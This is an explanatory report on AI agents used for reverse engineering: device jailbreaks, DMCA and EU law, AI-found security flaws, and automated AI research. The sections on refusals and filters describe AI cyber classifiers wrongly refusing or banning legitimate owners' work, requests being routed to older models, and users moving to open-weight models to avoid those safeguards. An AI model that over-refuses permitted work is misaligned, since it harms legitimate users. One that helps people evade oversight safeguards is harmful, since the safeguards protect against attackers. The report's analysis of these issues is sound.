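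Adobe's page for people with unlicensed versions of its applications lists what paying customers get, including security updates, bug fixes, customer support, and automatic saving to the cloud. An independent copy such as PhotoCraft can have its own updates, but it doesn't get Adobe's. It also starts without the fixes that Adobe has made since 1990 for particular printers, cameras and damaged files. Many of these fixes are as hard to discover from outside as the 1752 rule in `redate`.

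Hosted services are harder still to copy, because the code and AI models behind them stay on Adobe's servers. ArtCraft plans to cover part of the cost of its free applications by selling access to AI models that generate images and video, which is also a hosted service. If that income falls, other people may legally continue the project, but they would have to maintain a large codebase that an AI helped to write in a few weeks.

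Even an inferior copy can affect the original's price. A company that needs only basic image editing could use PhotoCraft to negotiate a discount from Adobe, or buy fewer licences. Tedium's *What ArtCraft's Vibe-Coded Apps Say About Adobe* (2026) treats the project partly as a warning about what happens when companies ignore their users. Easier cancellation and lower prices would be cheaper for Adobe than a long lawsuit. Adobe normally publishes its September–November results in mid-December, so no sales figures yet show whether customers are leaving.

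## Reverse Engineer Anything: device locks and the AI companies' restrictions

ArtCraft's agents wrote new programs that imitate Adobe's. In October 2026 many people began using agents to examine and change the software in televisions, cameras and other devices they owned. The best-known tool for this is Reverse Engineer Anything (REA), an open-source project by a developer known as morluto.

REA connects an existing AI agent, such as Claude Code or Codex, to the programs that human analysts use, including the decompiler Ghidra. It contains no AI model of its own. Suppose an owner asks how the search function in a notes application works. The agent calls REA to inspect the application, and REA runs a suitable tool on the owner's computer. The agent then uses the returned code to make further queries or write its own version. The project's page (morluto, in *REA*) lists about 40 kinds of target,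 from websites and Android applications to device firmware.

One showcase in Reverse Engineer Anything is a function from the old game DX-Ball that sets how far left or right a sound plays. The rebuilt function matched the original's output in 3,205 comparisons and compiled to the same 63 bytes. That meets the standard of a matching decompilation, but only for a tiny part of the game.

REA had more than 342,000 stars on GitHub by 20 October and 445,800 by late November. Starring a project takes one click, so these figures measure interest in REA rather than use. The analysis runs on the user's machine, but the agent sends the results to the company that runs its model, so that company can screen them.

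### Televisions, mirrors and cameras

The most famous case began when a developer known as Gathin, annoyed that their parents' Xiaomi television showed an advertisement before anyone could open Netflix, gave Claude Code the model number. Claude found the set on the home network, switched off 25 of Xiaomi's software components and wrote a simpler home screen, all without REA or decompilation. Gathin published the prompt and code as CleanYourTV, which had about 13,700 stars within days, according to 虎嗅网's *一位开发者让电视服用了Claude，这是它系统发生的变化* (2026).

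Леви (2026) points out in *«Меняется только оболочка»* that Claude used a standard Android developer tool for what people called hacking. The tool lets a computer on the same network list a television's components and disable them. An agent helps by working out which of several hundred components show advertisements or report what people watch, and which ones the television needs. Another owner's television had 600 to 650 megabytes of free memory after such a clean-up, up from about 370. Advertisements inside the streaming applications remain, because the changes affect only the television's own system.

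In *Fed up with ads and bloatware on your smart TV?*, Mehta (2026) counts hundreds of owners who have done something similar. If many more follow, manufacturers could lose a lot of money. In 2025 Roku made a gross loss of $82 million on its devices and a gross profit of about $2.16 billion on its platform, which includes advertising. Roku and other companies that sell cheap televisions on the same business model therefore have a strong reason to lock their sets more tightly.

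Owners have also modified devices that were limited or no longer worked. *‘Reverse-Engineer Anything’ Is the New Wild West of AI* (Koebler, 2026) describes owners turning picture frames into calendars, removing advertisements from baby monitors, and installing new software to revive Lululemon exercise mirrors that had stopped working. Photographers have restored hidden functions in Sony, Nikon, Ricoh and Fujifilm cameras, and someone got the game Doom running on a Hasselblad camera.

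Hobbyists did this before AI, sometimes spending hundreds of hours on one product. Willison (2026) explains that few experienced programmers bothered because the first version took a lot of work, and an undocumented device could change at any time and break it, which meant more work. With agents, both the first attempt and later repairs take little enough work to be worth trying.

Most of these reports come from the owners themselves, and people post their successes more readily than their failures. Mehta warns of dead televisions, broken applications and security holes. *Claude Code Stripped the Ads Off a Xiaomi TV in 90 Minutes* (Faisal, 2026) mentions one set that stopped working after an agent disabled a component it needed. Faisal also notes that the developer connection is unencrypted, so owners should switch it off afterwards so that other devices on the network can't take control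 of the television. A revived gadget has only its owner to repair its new software. Mike Nolan, one of the developers behind Malus, told Koebler that software takes a lot of work to maintain and that many AI-made copies may be too unreliable to use.

A person who claims to make guitar pedals wrote on Hacker News that an agent had used the same methods to decompile three competitors' products in 72 hours, and that the results could be put in a box and sold. Nobody appears to have confirmed the story. Studying the pedals may well be lawful, but selling their code would be ordinary copyright infringement.

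### A jailbreak for the Switch 2

Game consoles have much stronger locks than televisions. Jailbreaking a console removes the maker's limits on what it can run. On 22 October 2026 the security researcher Sammy Hajhamid announced a jailbreak for Nintendo's Switch 2, made with OpenAI's Codex. TechSpot's *Nintendo Switch 2 jailbreaking is here, with homebrew, modding, and reverse engineering* (2026) reports that Codex did most of the work, which took about two weeks. The jailbreak let people run their own software, modify games and back up their saved progress, but they had to repeat it whenever the console restarted.

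The Switch 2 exploit worked on the newest firmware for less than three weeks. Doolan (2026) reports in *Switch 2 Supposedly Jailbroken Via Software-Only Exploit* that Nintendo's update of 10 November fixed the vulnerability. Consoles without the update are presumably still vulnerable.

A new PlayStation 5 jailbreak also appeared in the autumn. Hawking (2026), in *The Jailbreak Floodgates Are Opening for Sony's Playstation*, wonders whether AI helped, but offers no evidence. Hawking's larger worry for console makers is that they may one day face a jailbreak within hours of each update. Companies can't sue everyone who owns a console and an AI subscription the way they can sue a few specialists.

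### Section 1201

Court rulings that let engineers study a program do not settle whether they may break a lock to reach it. In the United States, that depends on section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, which forbids circumventing a technical measure that "effectively controls access" to a copyrighted work, even if nothing is copied. Circumvention includes decrypting the work and bypassing or disabling the lock without the copyright owner's authority. Firmware is a copyrighted work, so the law applies to many household products.

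The television clean-ups are probably not circumvention, because the manufacturers supply the developer tool and let owners switch it on. Getting past a signature check to install different firmware is much riskier.

The same section also bans tools and services that are designed primarily for circumvention, have little other commercial use, or are marketed for circumvention. Courts can award $200 to $2,500 for each act or device. Someone who breaks the law wilfully and for commercial gain also risks prison.

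Two permanent exceptions matter here:

- **Interoperability.** A lawful user of a program may break a lock to find out what an independently written program needs in order to work with it, provided that the information isn't already readily available and the work doesn't infringe copyright.
- **Security testing.** A person may break a lock to find and correct a flaw in good faith, with the permission of the owner or operator of the computer.

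The interoperability exception is narrower than it looks. In *Davidson v. Jung*, the Battle.net case, the Eighth Circuit refused to apply it to the volunteers' substitute server, partly because the server also let people play unauthorised copies of the games.

Every three years the Librarian of Congress adds temporary exemptions, on the advice of the US Copyright Office. The current ones took effect in October 2024:

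| Device | What the exemption allows |
|---|---|
| Smartphones, smart televisions, voice assistants, routers | running other lawfully obtained software |
| Consumer devices in general | diagnosis, maintenance and repair |
| Game consoles | repairing or replacing the optical drive, after which the owner must restore the lock |
| Lawfully acquired devices | good-faith security research |

Repair means getting a device to work as its maker originally specified, so reviving a dead exercise mirror fits the repair exemption better than turning a picture frame into a calendar. Hawking explains that the console exemption clearly doesn't cover a jailbreak. The Librarian refused a broader console exemption in 2012 because the locks also protect the games, and removing them makes piracy easier.

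These exemptions also protect an owner who breaks a lock but not someone who supplies the tool, so the law may allow owners to unlock a device but stop others from giving them the tool to do it. Coding agents partly solve this problem, because an owner can have one write the tool at home and nobody has to distribute it. The ban on services probably doesn't apply to the AI company either, since a coding agent has so many other uses, but a company that advertised its agent for breaking locks would be in a weaker legal position.

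The Copyright Office's tenth proceeding will determine which exemptions apply from October 2027. Existing exemptions lapse unless someone asks to renew them, and renewal is simple if nobody raises a serious objection. Anyone seeking a new exemption must provide evidence that a lock is hindering lawful uses. The revived gadgets could serve as evidence, while console makers could cite the Switch 2 to argue that AI enables more people to jailbreak devices.

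### Garage doors and printer cartridges

Manufacturers soon tried to use section 1201 against competitors whose products had little to do with piracy. One was Chamberlain, which sold garage door openers whose remote controls sent a different code each time. Skylink sold a universal remote that opened the same doors. In *Chamberlain v. Skylink* (2004), Chamberlain argued that Skylink's remote bypassed its lock and gave users unauthorised access to the software inside the opener.

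The Federal Circuit rejected the claim. Customers who had bought an opener were entitled to use its software, and opening their own garage doors did not infringe copyright. The court held that section 1201 applies only when the access has a reasonable connection to infringement. Otherwise, a company could add a lock and a few lines of code to any product and control what customers used with it.

*Lexmark v. Static Control*, a Sixth Circuit decision from the same year, concerned printers that rejected toner cartridges without the right chip. Static Control made a chip that let other companies' cartridges work. Lexmark argued that its lock controlled access to the program that ran the printer. The court disagreed, because anyone who bought the printer could read that program straight from its memory. The lock only stopped people from using the program with other cartridges.

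Suppose a company sells a coffee machine that accepts only the company's capsules and runs unencrypted firmware. Both rulings would help an owner who had an agent disable the capsule check, because the firmware was already readable and the owner wants to make coffee rather than copy the firmware. Neither ruling is much help with a console jailbreak, because console makers encrypt their firmware and games, and the same lock keeps out pirated copies.

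Not all American courts accept *Chamberlain*. In *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010), a case about a program that played World of Warcraft automatically, the Ninth Circuit held that breaking an access control can violate section 1201 even with no connection to infringement. But it agreed with the reasoning in *Lexmark* and found no lock on the game code that players could already read on their own disks. An owner in California therefore has a stronger defence in showing that the code was open to reading than in showing that the purpose was innocent.

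### The European rules

The Software Directive is more lenient than section 1201 about removing locks on software. It requires countries to act against people who distribute tools whose only intended purpose is to remove a program's protection, or who possess such tools for commercial purposes. It doesn't require them to punish an owner who removes a lock at home, though national laws may go further.

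A separate directive from 2001 protects locks on other works, such as films and music, and does cover the act of circumvention. In *Nintendo v. PC Box* (2014), the EU's Court of Justice applied this directive to consoles because games include pictures and sound as well as code. But the lock must be proportionate, so national courts must consider whether another measure would have prevented piracy while interfering less with lawful uses. They must also consider how people actually use the device that defeats the lock.

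The same court ruled in *Sony v. Datel* (2024) that a cheating program didn't infringe the copyright in a game's software when it changed only the values the game stored in memory while running, without reproducing the game's code. Some changes to a device work this way, but replacing its firmware usually doesn't.

Since 31 July 2026 a European repair directive has also barred manufacturers of listed products, including phones and televisions, from using software to impede repair without a legitimate and objective reason, such as the protection of intellectual property. This helps someone whose television's software blocks a replacement part, but not someone who wants to remove the television's advertisements.

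### Refusals and account bans

None of these laws requires AI companies to block reverse engineering, but the companies' safeguards against cyberattacks began to catch it. From September 2026, users of Claude Code reported false alarms on its public issue tracker. One was analysing a network driver for their own 3D printer, and another was studying an old game with Ghidra.

In October, users of OpenAI's Codex reported warnings, restrictions and bans. A developer who had worked on Samsung televisions lost an account for "cyber abuse" but described the work as purely local reverse engineering. On 26 October Tarun Gogineni, an engineer at OpenAI, replied on X that the blocks were "mostly accidental" and came from "difficult decision boundaries". Gogineni added that OpenAI did not prohibit reverse engineering with Codex and was fixing the problem.

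By early November, members of REA's online community were reporting that Claude refused to decompile anything. Decomp.wtf, a website that had made it easier to reverse-engineer software and games, also shut down. Koebler (2026) collected these cases in *'Reverse Engineer Anything'* on 10 November and called them a crackdown.

In *Coding-Agenten bremsen Reverse Engineering aus*, Cornelißen (2026) checked the companies' own pages the next day and found no ban at either. Anthropic's documentation describes automatic classifiers that look mainly for cybersecurity and biology. When a classifier flags a cybersecurity request to a Fable model or Opus 5.5, Claude Code sends it to the older Claude Opus 4.8, and the session stays on that model until the user switches back. According to the documentation, this is "expected routing" and does not count against the account. Anthropic's announcement of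 Fable 5.2 lists looking for vulnerabilities in binaries among the affected work.

Users lose some capability when they are switched to Opus 4.8, but Cornelißen finds that it still does the work. It is also newer than Opus 4.7, the model that rebuilt gotree. These findings are hard to reconcile with the reports of outright refusal. Opus 4.8 may have declined some requests itself, or the users may have chosen a model without this fallback.

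Anthropic's usage policy forbids looking for vulnerabilities in other people's systems without permission, but does not rule out security research on systems the user owns. OpenAI acknowledges on its Codex page that legitimate work "can still trigger a safeguard". Both companies offer verification programmes for people who do security work. Anthropic's is open to individuals, including independent researchers and volunteers who maintain open-source software, and OpenAI's covers defensive work. Neither programme guarantees approval, and someone who only wants to fix their own television is unlikely to apply.

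### What a filter can know

A request to decompile a router's firmware and explain how it checks passwords could come from an owner who is locked out, a researcher who intends to report a flaw, or a criminal. All three may send the same text and the same firmware, so no classifier can distinguish them by the text alone.

Even a filter with some other clue to go on would mostly stop innocent people if attackers are rare. Suppose that one request in a thousand comes from an attacker, and that the filter catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. The share of flagged requests that come from attackers is then

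$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.001}{0.9 \times 0.001 + 0.05 \times 0.999} \approx 0.018,$$

or about 2%. The numbers are invented, and nobody outside the companies knows the real ones. But the filter could still be worthwhile, because one flaw in a popular router can endanger every household that has one, while a false alarm may cost an owner an evening.

The harm from a false alarm depends on how the company responds. Passing the request to an older model is a mild response for owners and attackers alike. A ban also stops everything else a person does with the account, so it needs much stronger evidence than a single request to decompile something. Anthropic's approach is therefore easier to defend than the bans OpenAI's users reported, provided the older model is less dangerous.

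Koebler sees the restrictions as big companies protecting one another. AI companies trained their models on material from the whole internet, but now stop customers from using those models to take control of products they have paid for. The restrictions do affect some owners, but the evidence that they are meant to protect manufacturers is weak, since neither company has announced a policy against modifying devices and the documented filters concern cyberattacks. The filters are also triggered by mistake where no manufacturer has an interest, as apparently happened with Fable 5 on ProgramBench's open-source programs.

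Faisal cites Luke Dicken, a former head of AI at the game publisher Take-Two, who predicts that manufacturers will respond with more intrusive locks and with more streaming, since people can't decompile software that never reaches them. The maker of the M-Vave FM-1, a cheap synthesiser, instead released open firmware for people to modify.

### The move to open-weight models

Cornelißen mentions security consultants who have responded to the restrictions by switching to open-weight models such as GLM, from the Chinese company Z.ai. Users who run a model on their own machine have no outside classifier to contend with and no account to lose, but the law on device locks still applies to them.

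Switching to an open-weight model has drawbacks. In SRE-Bench's public tests, GPT-6 Astra solved more than half of the binaries, while the open-weight GLM-5.2 solved none. Newer open-weight models are better, and disabling a television's advertisements is far easier than anything in that benchmark. But running a large model at home takes expensive hardware and some skill. Criminals who expect to profit will make the effort more readily than someone whose picture frame has stopped working, so the restrictions may deter the wrong people. The restrictions also give AI companies less chance to notice an attack, because the companies can't monitor a model that runs elsewhere.

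The developer of an open-weight model has to build in any safeguard before releasing it. One option is to leave cyberattack material out of the training, but finding a flaw takes much the same skill as repairing one, and a model can learn to read code and test its guesses from ordinary programming. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power could also train the model on the missing material. Leaving it out would weaken the model for owners and researchers as well as criminals, and there would be no verification programme to restore the ability to legitimate users.

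## Security flaws in closed-source devices and industrial systems

An owner who takes over a television normally affects only that television. In early 2026, when the owner of a robot vacuum cleaner tried something just as harmless, about 7,000 vacuums belonging to other people also responded.

Sammy Azdoufal, a software engineer, had a Romo, a vacuum made by the drone company DJI, and wanted to steer it with a PlayStation 5 controller. DroneXL (2026) reports that Azdoufal used Claude Code to work out how DJI's phone app communicates with the company's servers, then built a replacement for the app. The app identifies its user to the server with a secret code called a token. Azdoufal presented the token for one vacuum, and the server gave access to Romos in 24 countries.

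The Romo has a camera and a microphone and maps the rooms it cleans. The server exposed live pictures, sound, cleaning routes and floor plans. Azdoufal's software collected more than 100,000 messages in nine minutes. Azdoufal, who was in Barcelona, could pick out one vacuum by its serial number, see that it was cleaning with its battery at 80%, and draw a plan of the home. The software also received data from some of DJI's portable power stations, because they used the same servers.

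### How a replacement app exposed the fault

Android Authority's *How one guy accidentally hacked all a company's robot vacuums* (2026) attributes the flaw to insufficient authentication, which would mean that the server did not properly check who was connecting. According to DroneXL's more precise account, the server did check that a user's token was genuine, but not which machines that user was allowed to see. DJI's own app presumably requested only the user's own vacuum, so the missing check made no difference to ordinary customers. But anyone can write another app that requests other people's vacuums, so the server has to check permissions itself.

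DJI pointed out that it had always encrypted the connection. Encryption stops outsiders from reading data on its way to a customer, but it doesn't help when the server sends the data to the wrong customer.

Azdoufal never needed the server's code, so keeping it secret did not hide the fault. A skilled person could have found the fault without AI by rebuilding the app by hand. Lichtenberg (2026), in *One man accidentally gained access to thousands of robot vacuums*, warns that AI coding tools let people with less technical knowledge find such flaws. That is plausible, though Azdoufal himself writes software for a living. It is more certain that many more people will attempt projects like his, and that some will find flaws they weren't looking for.

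### DJI's response

According to DJI's *Security and Continuous Improvement*, the company found the fault in late January during a routine review. Two outside researchers then reported it through DJI's bug bounty programme, which pays people for reporting flaws. DJI made repairs on 8 and 10 February, and customers did not have to do anything.

According to DroneXL, thousands of vacuums were still responding to Azdoufal when DJI told The Verge, which broke the story, that it had fixed the problem. The first fix had missed some of the servers. At least one other serious flaw was still open on 17 February, and The Verge agreed not to describe it until DJI had fixed it.

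DJI found no evidence that anyone misused customers' data and attributes the unusual activity mainly to researchers. Outsiders can't check this without the company's records. DroneDJ's *DJI fixes ROMO security bug that exposed thousands of homes* (2026) reports that DJI promised Azdoufal $30,000. The company confirmed paying a researcher but did not confirm which one or for which finding.

This was still an improvement on 2017. DJI promised the researcher Kevin Finisterre the same sum that year for reporting exposed customer records, then threatened legal action under the main American anti-hacking law, according to DroneXL. Such threats will do more damage now that owners are finding flaws by accident, because owners have less reason than professionals to risk reporting them.

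DJI could act within weeks because the fault was on its own servers, but a flaw in a device's software takes much longer to remove.

### What the AI companies have found without source code

AI companies have reported thousands of flaws, but in most cases the model could read the source code. Only some of their results bear on closed software:

| Published | Targets | Could the model read the source? | Result |
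|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, April 2026 | closed browsers, operating systems and phone firmware | no | flaws found, no count given |
| Anthropic, June 2026 | 21 Windows flaws that Microsoft had already fixed | no | full control through 8 |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | a browser and an operating system | yes | working attacks on both |
| Irregular's tests for OpenAI, September 2026 | 226 challenges on real software and hardware | not stated | 86 solved |
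| Anthropic, November 2026 | 680 open-source projects | yes | 5,087 flaws disclosed |

The April results came from Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic at first gave only to about 50 organisations. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe having the model reconstruct plausible source code from a binary, search it for flaws, and check them against the original file. Some of the flaws would let an attacker shut down servers remotely, and others gave full control of smartphones or desktop computers. Carlini and colleagues name no products because no vendor had yet released a fix.

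The researchers worked offline and followed each vendor's bug bounty rules. They also published cryptographic fingerprints of at least two of the reports. A fingerprint doesn't reveal what a report says, but once Anthropic releases the report, anyone can use the fingerprint to confirm that the report existed in April and hasn't changed. Anthropic promises to release each report within 135 days of notifying the vendor, and until then the fingerprint proves only that some document exists.

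The June results are easier to judge. They concern N-days, which are flaws that a vendor has announced and patched but that remain on machines whose owners have not installed the patch. A patch also helps attackers, because comparing the old and new binaries shows roughly where the flaw was. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 21 Windows kernel flaws that Microsoft had patched in January and February, after the models' training data ended. The models received only what an attacker would have had on the day Microsoft released the patch.

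Mythos Preview crashed an unpatched system using 18 of the 21 flaws in under six hours, for about $2,200. With eight of the flaws, it gained full control of the computer from an ordinary user account, for $15,700. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 as unlikely or less likely to be exploited, and the model caused crashes with 13 of those. Administrators may need to stop using these ratings to decide which patches can wait.

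The lack of source code seems to have made little difference. In a parallel test on Firefox, where the model could read the source code of each fix, it caused crashes with 14 of 18 flaws and built full attacks from eight. The two tests used different targets and graders, so the rates aren't strictly comparable. Windows is also an easier closed target than most, because Microsoft publishes the names of many functions and a short description of each flaw, while makers of small devices often publish neither.

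Claude Opus 4.8, which receives flagged requests from Claude Code, used 15 flaws to crash the system but did not gain full control through any of them. This supports Anthropic's use of the model as a fallback, although Xiao and colleagues write that it came close to doing so.

OpenAI's results with GPT-6 Astra led it to rate a model "Critical", its highest cybersecurity risk level, for the first time. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes tests in which the model attacked a well-protected browser and operating system. According to the system card, experts supervised for safety but gave no ideas, and up to 64 helper agents could work at once. The browser attack took 29 hours on a version that turned out to lack some protections, and adapting it to the official release took another 12. The operating system attack took less than 12 hours. Astra had the source code of both, so these successes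 don't show how well it could attack a product if it had only the binary.

In tests by Irregular, an outside laboratory, Astra solved 86 challenges, compared with 34 for its predecessor, and found previously unknown flaws in mobile phones and cloud databases. It did not successfully attack any fully hardened target or solve any of the seven hardest challenges. OpenAI's own testers saw stronger performance, possibly because Astra had source code, more time and more helpers in their tests. OpenAI and Irregular are reporting the flaws to the makers of the affected products and not publishing the details.

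### False alarms and the queue for repairs

False alarms waste the time of the people who have to check a model's findings. *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026), an essay by Bruce Schneier and David Lie on Schneier on Security, criticises Anthropic's April announcement for not giving the rate of false alarms in Mythos Preview's raw output. Techzine reports a partial answer from May, when outside security firms had checked 1,752 of the model's more serious findings in open-source software and confirmed 90.6% of them.

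Nobody appears to have published the equivalent rate for binaries. It could well be worse, because a flaw the model finds may exist only in its own faulty reconstruction of the source code. Checking against the original binary catches some of these errors. A crash or a successful takeover, as in the Windows test, is much better evidence than a written report.

Repairs have not kept up with discoveries. Anthropic (2026) reports that 629 (about 12%) of the 5,087 flaws it had disclosed by 2 November were known to be repaired. Some of the disclosures were recent, so this share should rise. Techzine reports that some maintainers have asked Anthropic to slow down, and OpenAI now considers repair the bottleneck.

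These are open-source projects, so a user with enough skill can repair a flaw without waiting for the maintainer. Users of a closed product have to wait for the vendor, and outsiders know less about how long that takes. Help Net Security's *Anthropic* reports that Anthropic and its partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws. The partners include Apple and Microsoft, which can search their own products' source code, so the total can't be treated as a count of flaws found in binaries.

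### Medical devices, vehicles and industrial controllers

There is little public evidence on safety-critical systems. No AI company or independent laboratory appears to have published a count of flaws a model found in the firmware of medical devices, cars or industrial controllers. The closest results are for phones, unspecified hardware in Irregular's tests, and the imitation chip in SRE-Bench.

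In 2015 Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek took control of a moving Jeep over the internet, and Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles. In January 2025 CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, examined the firmware of a patient monitor made by the Chinese company Contec. It found that the monitor sent patients' data to a fixed internet address and could accept files from it. CISA called this a backdoor, and the FDA, which regulates medical devices, warned hospitals the same day. The security company Claroty thought it was more likely the result of careless design.

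These demonstrations did not depend on AI, and warnings about AI and safety-critical systems are mostly forecasts. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said in May 2025 that AI would almost certainly shorten the time between a flaw's disclosure and its exploitation, and that this would probably increase the threat to poorly protected industrial systems. Xiao and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about industrial, medical and household devices, but they tested only Firefox and Windows.

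Schneier and Lie argue that AI may be less effective against medical devices and control systems, because models do best on software that resembles their training data and little code for these systems is public. They add that an attacker with expert knowledge of such a system could compensate for this. A reader replied that the software in these fields is typically so insecure that nobody would need a model as strong as Mythos to attack it.

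The reader has a point, and SRE-Bench also weakens the first argument, since the best models solved nearly all of its private programs, which were unfamiliar to every model. But those programs ran on Linux or in an emulator. An agent studying a real pump or controller may have to deal with rare processors, missing manuals and hardware that it cannot easily restart, and it may break the only unit available. These obstacles probably matter more than unfamiliar code, and no published test measures them.

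### Why slow patching makes the risk worse

A device is exposed from the day attackers have a working exploit until the day its owner installs the repair. If both are counted in days from the release of the repair,

$$\text{exposure} = \max(0,\; t_{\text{installed}} - t_{\text{exploit}}).$$

The WannaCry attack of 2017, which disrupted British hospitals, came 59 days after Microsoft released a patch. A computer patched within 30 days was safe. If an exploit had been ready one day after the patch's release, the same computer would have been exposed for up to 29 days. A machine patched once a year would have been exposed for up to 306 days with the actual timing and up to 364 days with the faster exploit.

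For slowly patched machines, faster exploit development adds at most two months to an already very long exposure. Cheaper exploits are probably the larger danger. A rare industrial controller used to have some protection because few attackers would spend weeks of expert work on a product with a few thousand users. If developing an exploit costs only a few thousand dollars, or less, many more products become worth attacking.

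Owners of these machines often have good reasons to delay installing a security fix. A factory may stop its production line for maintenance only a few times a year, and a hospital can't take every infusion pump out of use at once. A faulty fix could also do more immediate harm than the flaw. In many cases only the manufacturer can change the firmware, and some manufacturers have closed or no longer support the model. After the Jeep demonstration, Fiat Chrysler had to post owners USB sticks containing the fix. The FDA does not normally need to review a change that only strengthens a device's security, so regulation is less of an obstacle than people sometimes assume.

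An owner who can't install a fix can still make the device harder to reach, for example by keeping it off the internet or on a separate network. The flaw remains, but an attacker must first get onto the device's network. The Windows attacks in the June test also required prior access, in their case an account on the computer.

### Malware, suppliers' binaries and lost source code

Agents can save malware analysts a lot of time, but false alarms and missed malware are both harmful. In August 2025 Microsoft described Project Ire, an agent that takes a suspicious file apart and decides whether it is malicious. Microsoft tested it on nearly 4,000 files that the company's other automated systems had been unable to classify. Of the files it flagged, 89% were malicious, so an analyst could have trusted most of its alarms. But it caught only about 26% of the malicious files, so a file it cleared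 could easily still have been malicious. These files were unusually hard to classify, and current models are far stronger.

Access to the best models is also uneven. When Astra launched in September 2026, its public version could review and repair code. OpenAI planned to open access to malware analysis later through Daybreak, its programme for defenders. Criminals don't need permission to write malware, so slow approval can leave defenders worse equipped than attackers.

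Buyers can use the same AI skills to check the software a supplier has sold them. Reviewing the source code isn't always enough. In the SolarWinds attack, discovered in 2020, intruders added a backdoor to a network management program while the company was compiling it, so the backdoor was in the binary but not in the stored source code. About 18,000 customers received the altered program. An AI agent that compared the binary with the source code, or with the previous release, might have noticed code with no obvious purpose.

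A more routine check is to identify the open-source libraries in a product. Techzine describes a flaw that Mythos Preview found in wolfSSL, an encryption library in billions of devices. The flaw would have let an attacker convincingly imitate a bank's website. The library's developers can fix their own code, but each manufacturer then has to put the fixed version into its firmware. Since 2023 the FDA has required makers of new connected medical devices to supply a list of the software components in each device. A hospital could have an agent compare that list with the firmware. If the agent finds an old version of wolfSSL, the hospital can ask the manufacturer about the fixed version, even if the agent has found no new flaw.

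Companies can lose the source code for their own software. When Microsoft repaired Equation Editor, an old component of Office, in 2017, outside researchers concluded from the changed bytes that someone had edited the binary by hand, and they suspected that Microsoft no longer had the source. Microsoft removed the component a few weeks later. An AI agent might now recover usable source from such a program. If the original compiler is still available, compiling the recovered source and getting a byte-for-byte match with the original binary would confirm it. The maintainers could then fix the flaw in the source and compile the program normally.

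Rewriting software can also prevent flaws. Xiao and colleagues recommend moving critical software to memory-safe languages such as Rust. Agents make this much cheaper, though the new version could introduce other flaws.

### When a correct copy is insecure

A copy can match the original on every test and still be unsafe, because tests mostly use inputs that a normal user might type. For example, `redate` might reject any line longer than 100 characters, but its manual doesn't mention the limit and nobody rebuilding the program tries a longer line. A copy written in C might give the same answer as the original for every ordinary date, but store a longer line in a space meant for 100 characters and let the rest overwrite neighbouring memory.

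Some weaknesses don't show in a program's output. A program that creates password-reset codes should use numbers that nobody can predict. A copy that derives them from the time of day would produce codes that look just as random, and a character-by-character comparison couldn't reveal the problem because the codes are supposed to differ each time. Comparing outputs also couldn't reveal that a copy stores passwords unencrypted.

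One vendor tested GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and rated 82% of its solutions functional but only 34% secure. If the vendor counted only working solutions as secure, then

$$\frac{0.34}{0.82} \approx 0.41,$$

so about three in five of the working solutions contained a security flaw. A result from a single vendor needs confirmation, and the percentages depend heavily on how it chose the tasks.

Independent researchers have also found that older models often write code that works but is insecure. *BaxBench* (Vero, Mündler et al., 2025) gave models written specifications for the server side of web applications, then ran both ordinary tests and real attacks on the results. The best model wrote a correct program in 62% of cases, and on average the attacks succeeded against about half of the correct programs. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang et al., 2025) used 200 tasks on which human programmers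 had previously introduced a flaw. An agent running Claude Sonnet 4 produced working code for 61% of the tasks and secure code for only 10.5%. Because the tasks were deliberately chosen to be prone to security flaws, the 10.5% figure is a poor guide to how often average code is secure.

None of these studies asked an agent to copy a running program. An agent that can probe the original with malformed inputs can see which ones it rejects and reproduce those checks. But it may also copy the original's flaws, and matching decompilation reproduces them exactly. Someone who rebuilt DJI's server from its behaviour in January 2026 would have observed that any customer with a valid token could see every vacuum, and might have recorded that as a feature.

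A strong model may notice that something is wrong with the software it copies. Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview can often distinguish what code is meant to do from what it actually does. For instance, it can recognise that a login page should keep strangers out. Matching the original's output doesn't require that ability, so whoever orders the copy should ask for a security review as a separate job. Choosing Rust helps but isn't sufficient. Mythos Preview found a memory flaw in a program written in a memory-safe language, in a section where the language lets programmers switch off its protections.

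Copied flaws also become more dangerous when the vendor patches the original. Attackers can use the patch to find the flaw, then try the same attack on the copy. The copy's owner may not know the flaw was copied too.

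## From rebuilding software to automating AI research

Researchers at AI companies write software to prepare data, train models on thousands of chips and test the results. An agent that can rebuild in hours a program that would take an engineer weeks might therefore do much of the work of building the next model. Better models would then speed up the research that produces still better ones, a cycle known as recursive self-improvement.

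The inference has three steps:

1. Agents can complete weeks of software engineering on their own.
2. Much of AI research is software engineering, such as writing training code, running experiments and fixing whatever crashes.
3. Agents can therefore do much of AI research, which will go faster as a result.

MirrorCode supports the first step only where agents have a reference program to check their work against. The main objection to the inference is that a researcher testing a new training method has no such program, because nobody knows yet whether the method works.

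The objection applies more to choosing experiments and interpreting their results than to engineering. A training program either runs or crashes, and a faster version should produce the same numbers as the slow one, so agents can check this work without knowing how the research will turn out. They have no comparable check on whether an experiment was worth running or whether its result supports the conclusion.

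The third step also depends on how much of the work is engineering. If agents do a share $p$ of a project $s$ times as fast, and the rest takes as long as before, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-p)+p/s}.$$

If half the work of AI research is engineering and agents do that half ten times as fast, research as a whole speeds up by a factor of about 1.8. Even if the engineering took no time, the speedup could not exceed 2. This calculation leaves out the experiments that researchers would otherwise have skipped but could try with faster engineering.

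### Reproducing published papers

Agents get the most help when they have a paper's code and data and only need to rerun them, which is what the benchmark CORE-Bench tests. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had saturated the benchmark fifteen months later. Some of its tasks were easier than they looked. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) describes a question that an agent could answer by counting rows in a data file, without reproducing any of the paper's results.

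PaperBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, required agents to read a machine-learning paper, write its code from scratch without seeing the original, and run the experiments. The papers' authors advised on the grading criteria. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) reports that the best agent in early 2025 scored 21%. On a subset of the papers, an agent scored 27%, compared with 41% for people. Models have since improved so much that these scores are mainly of historical interest.

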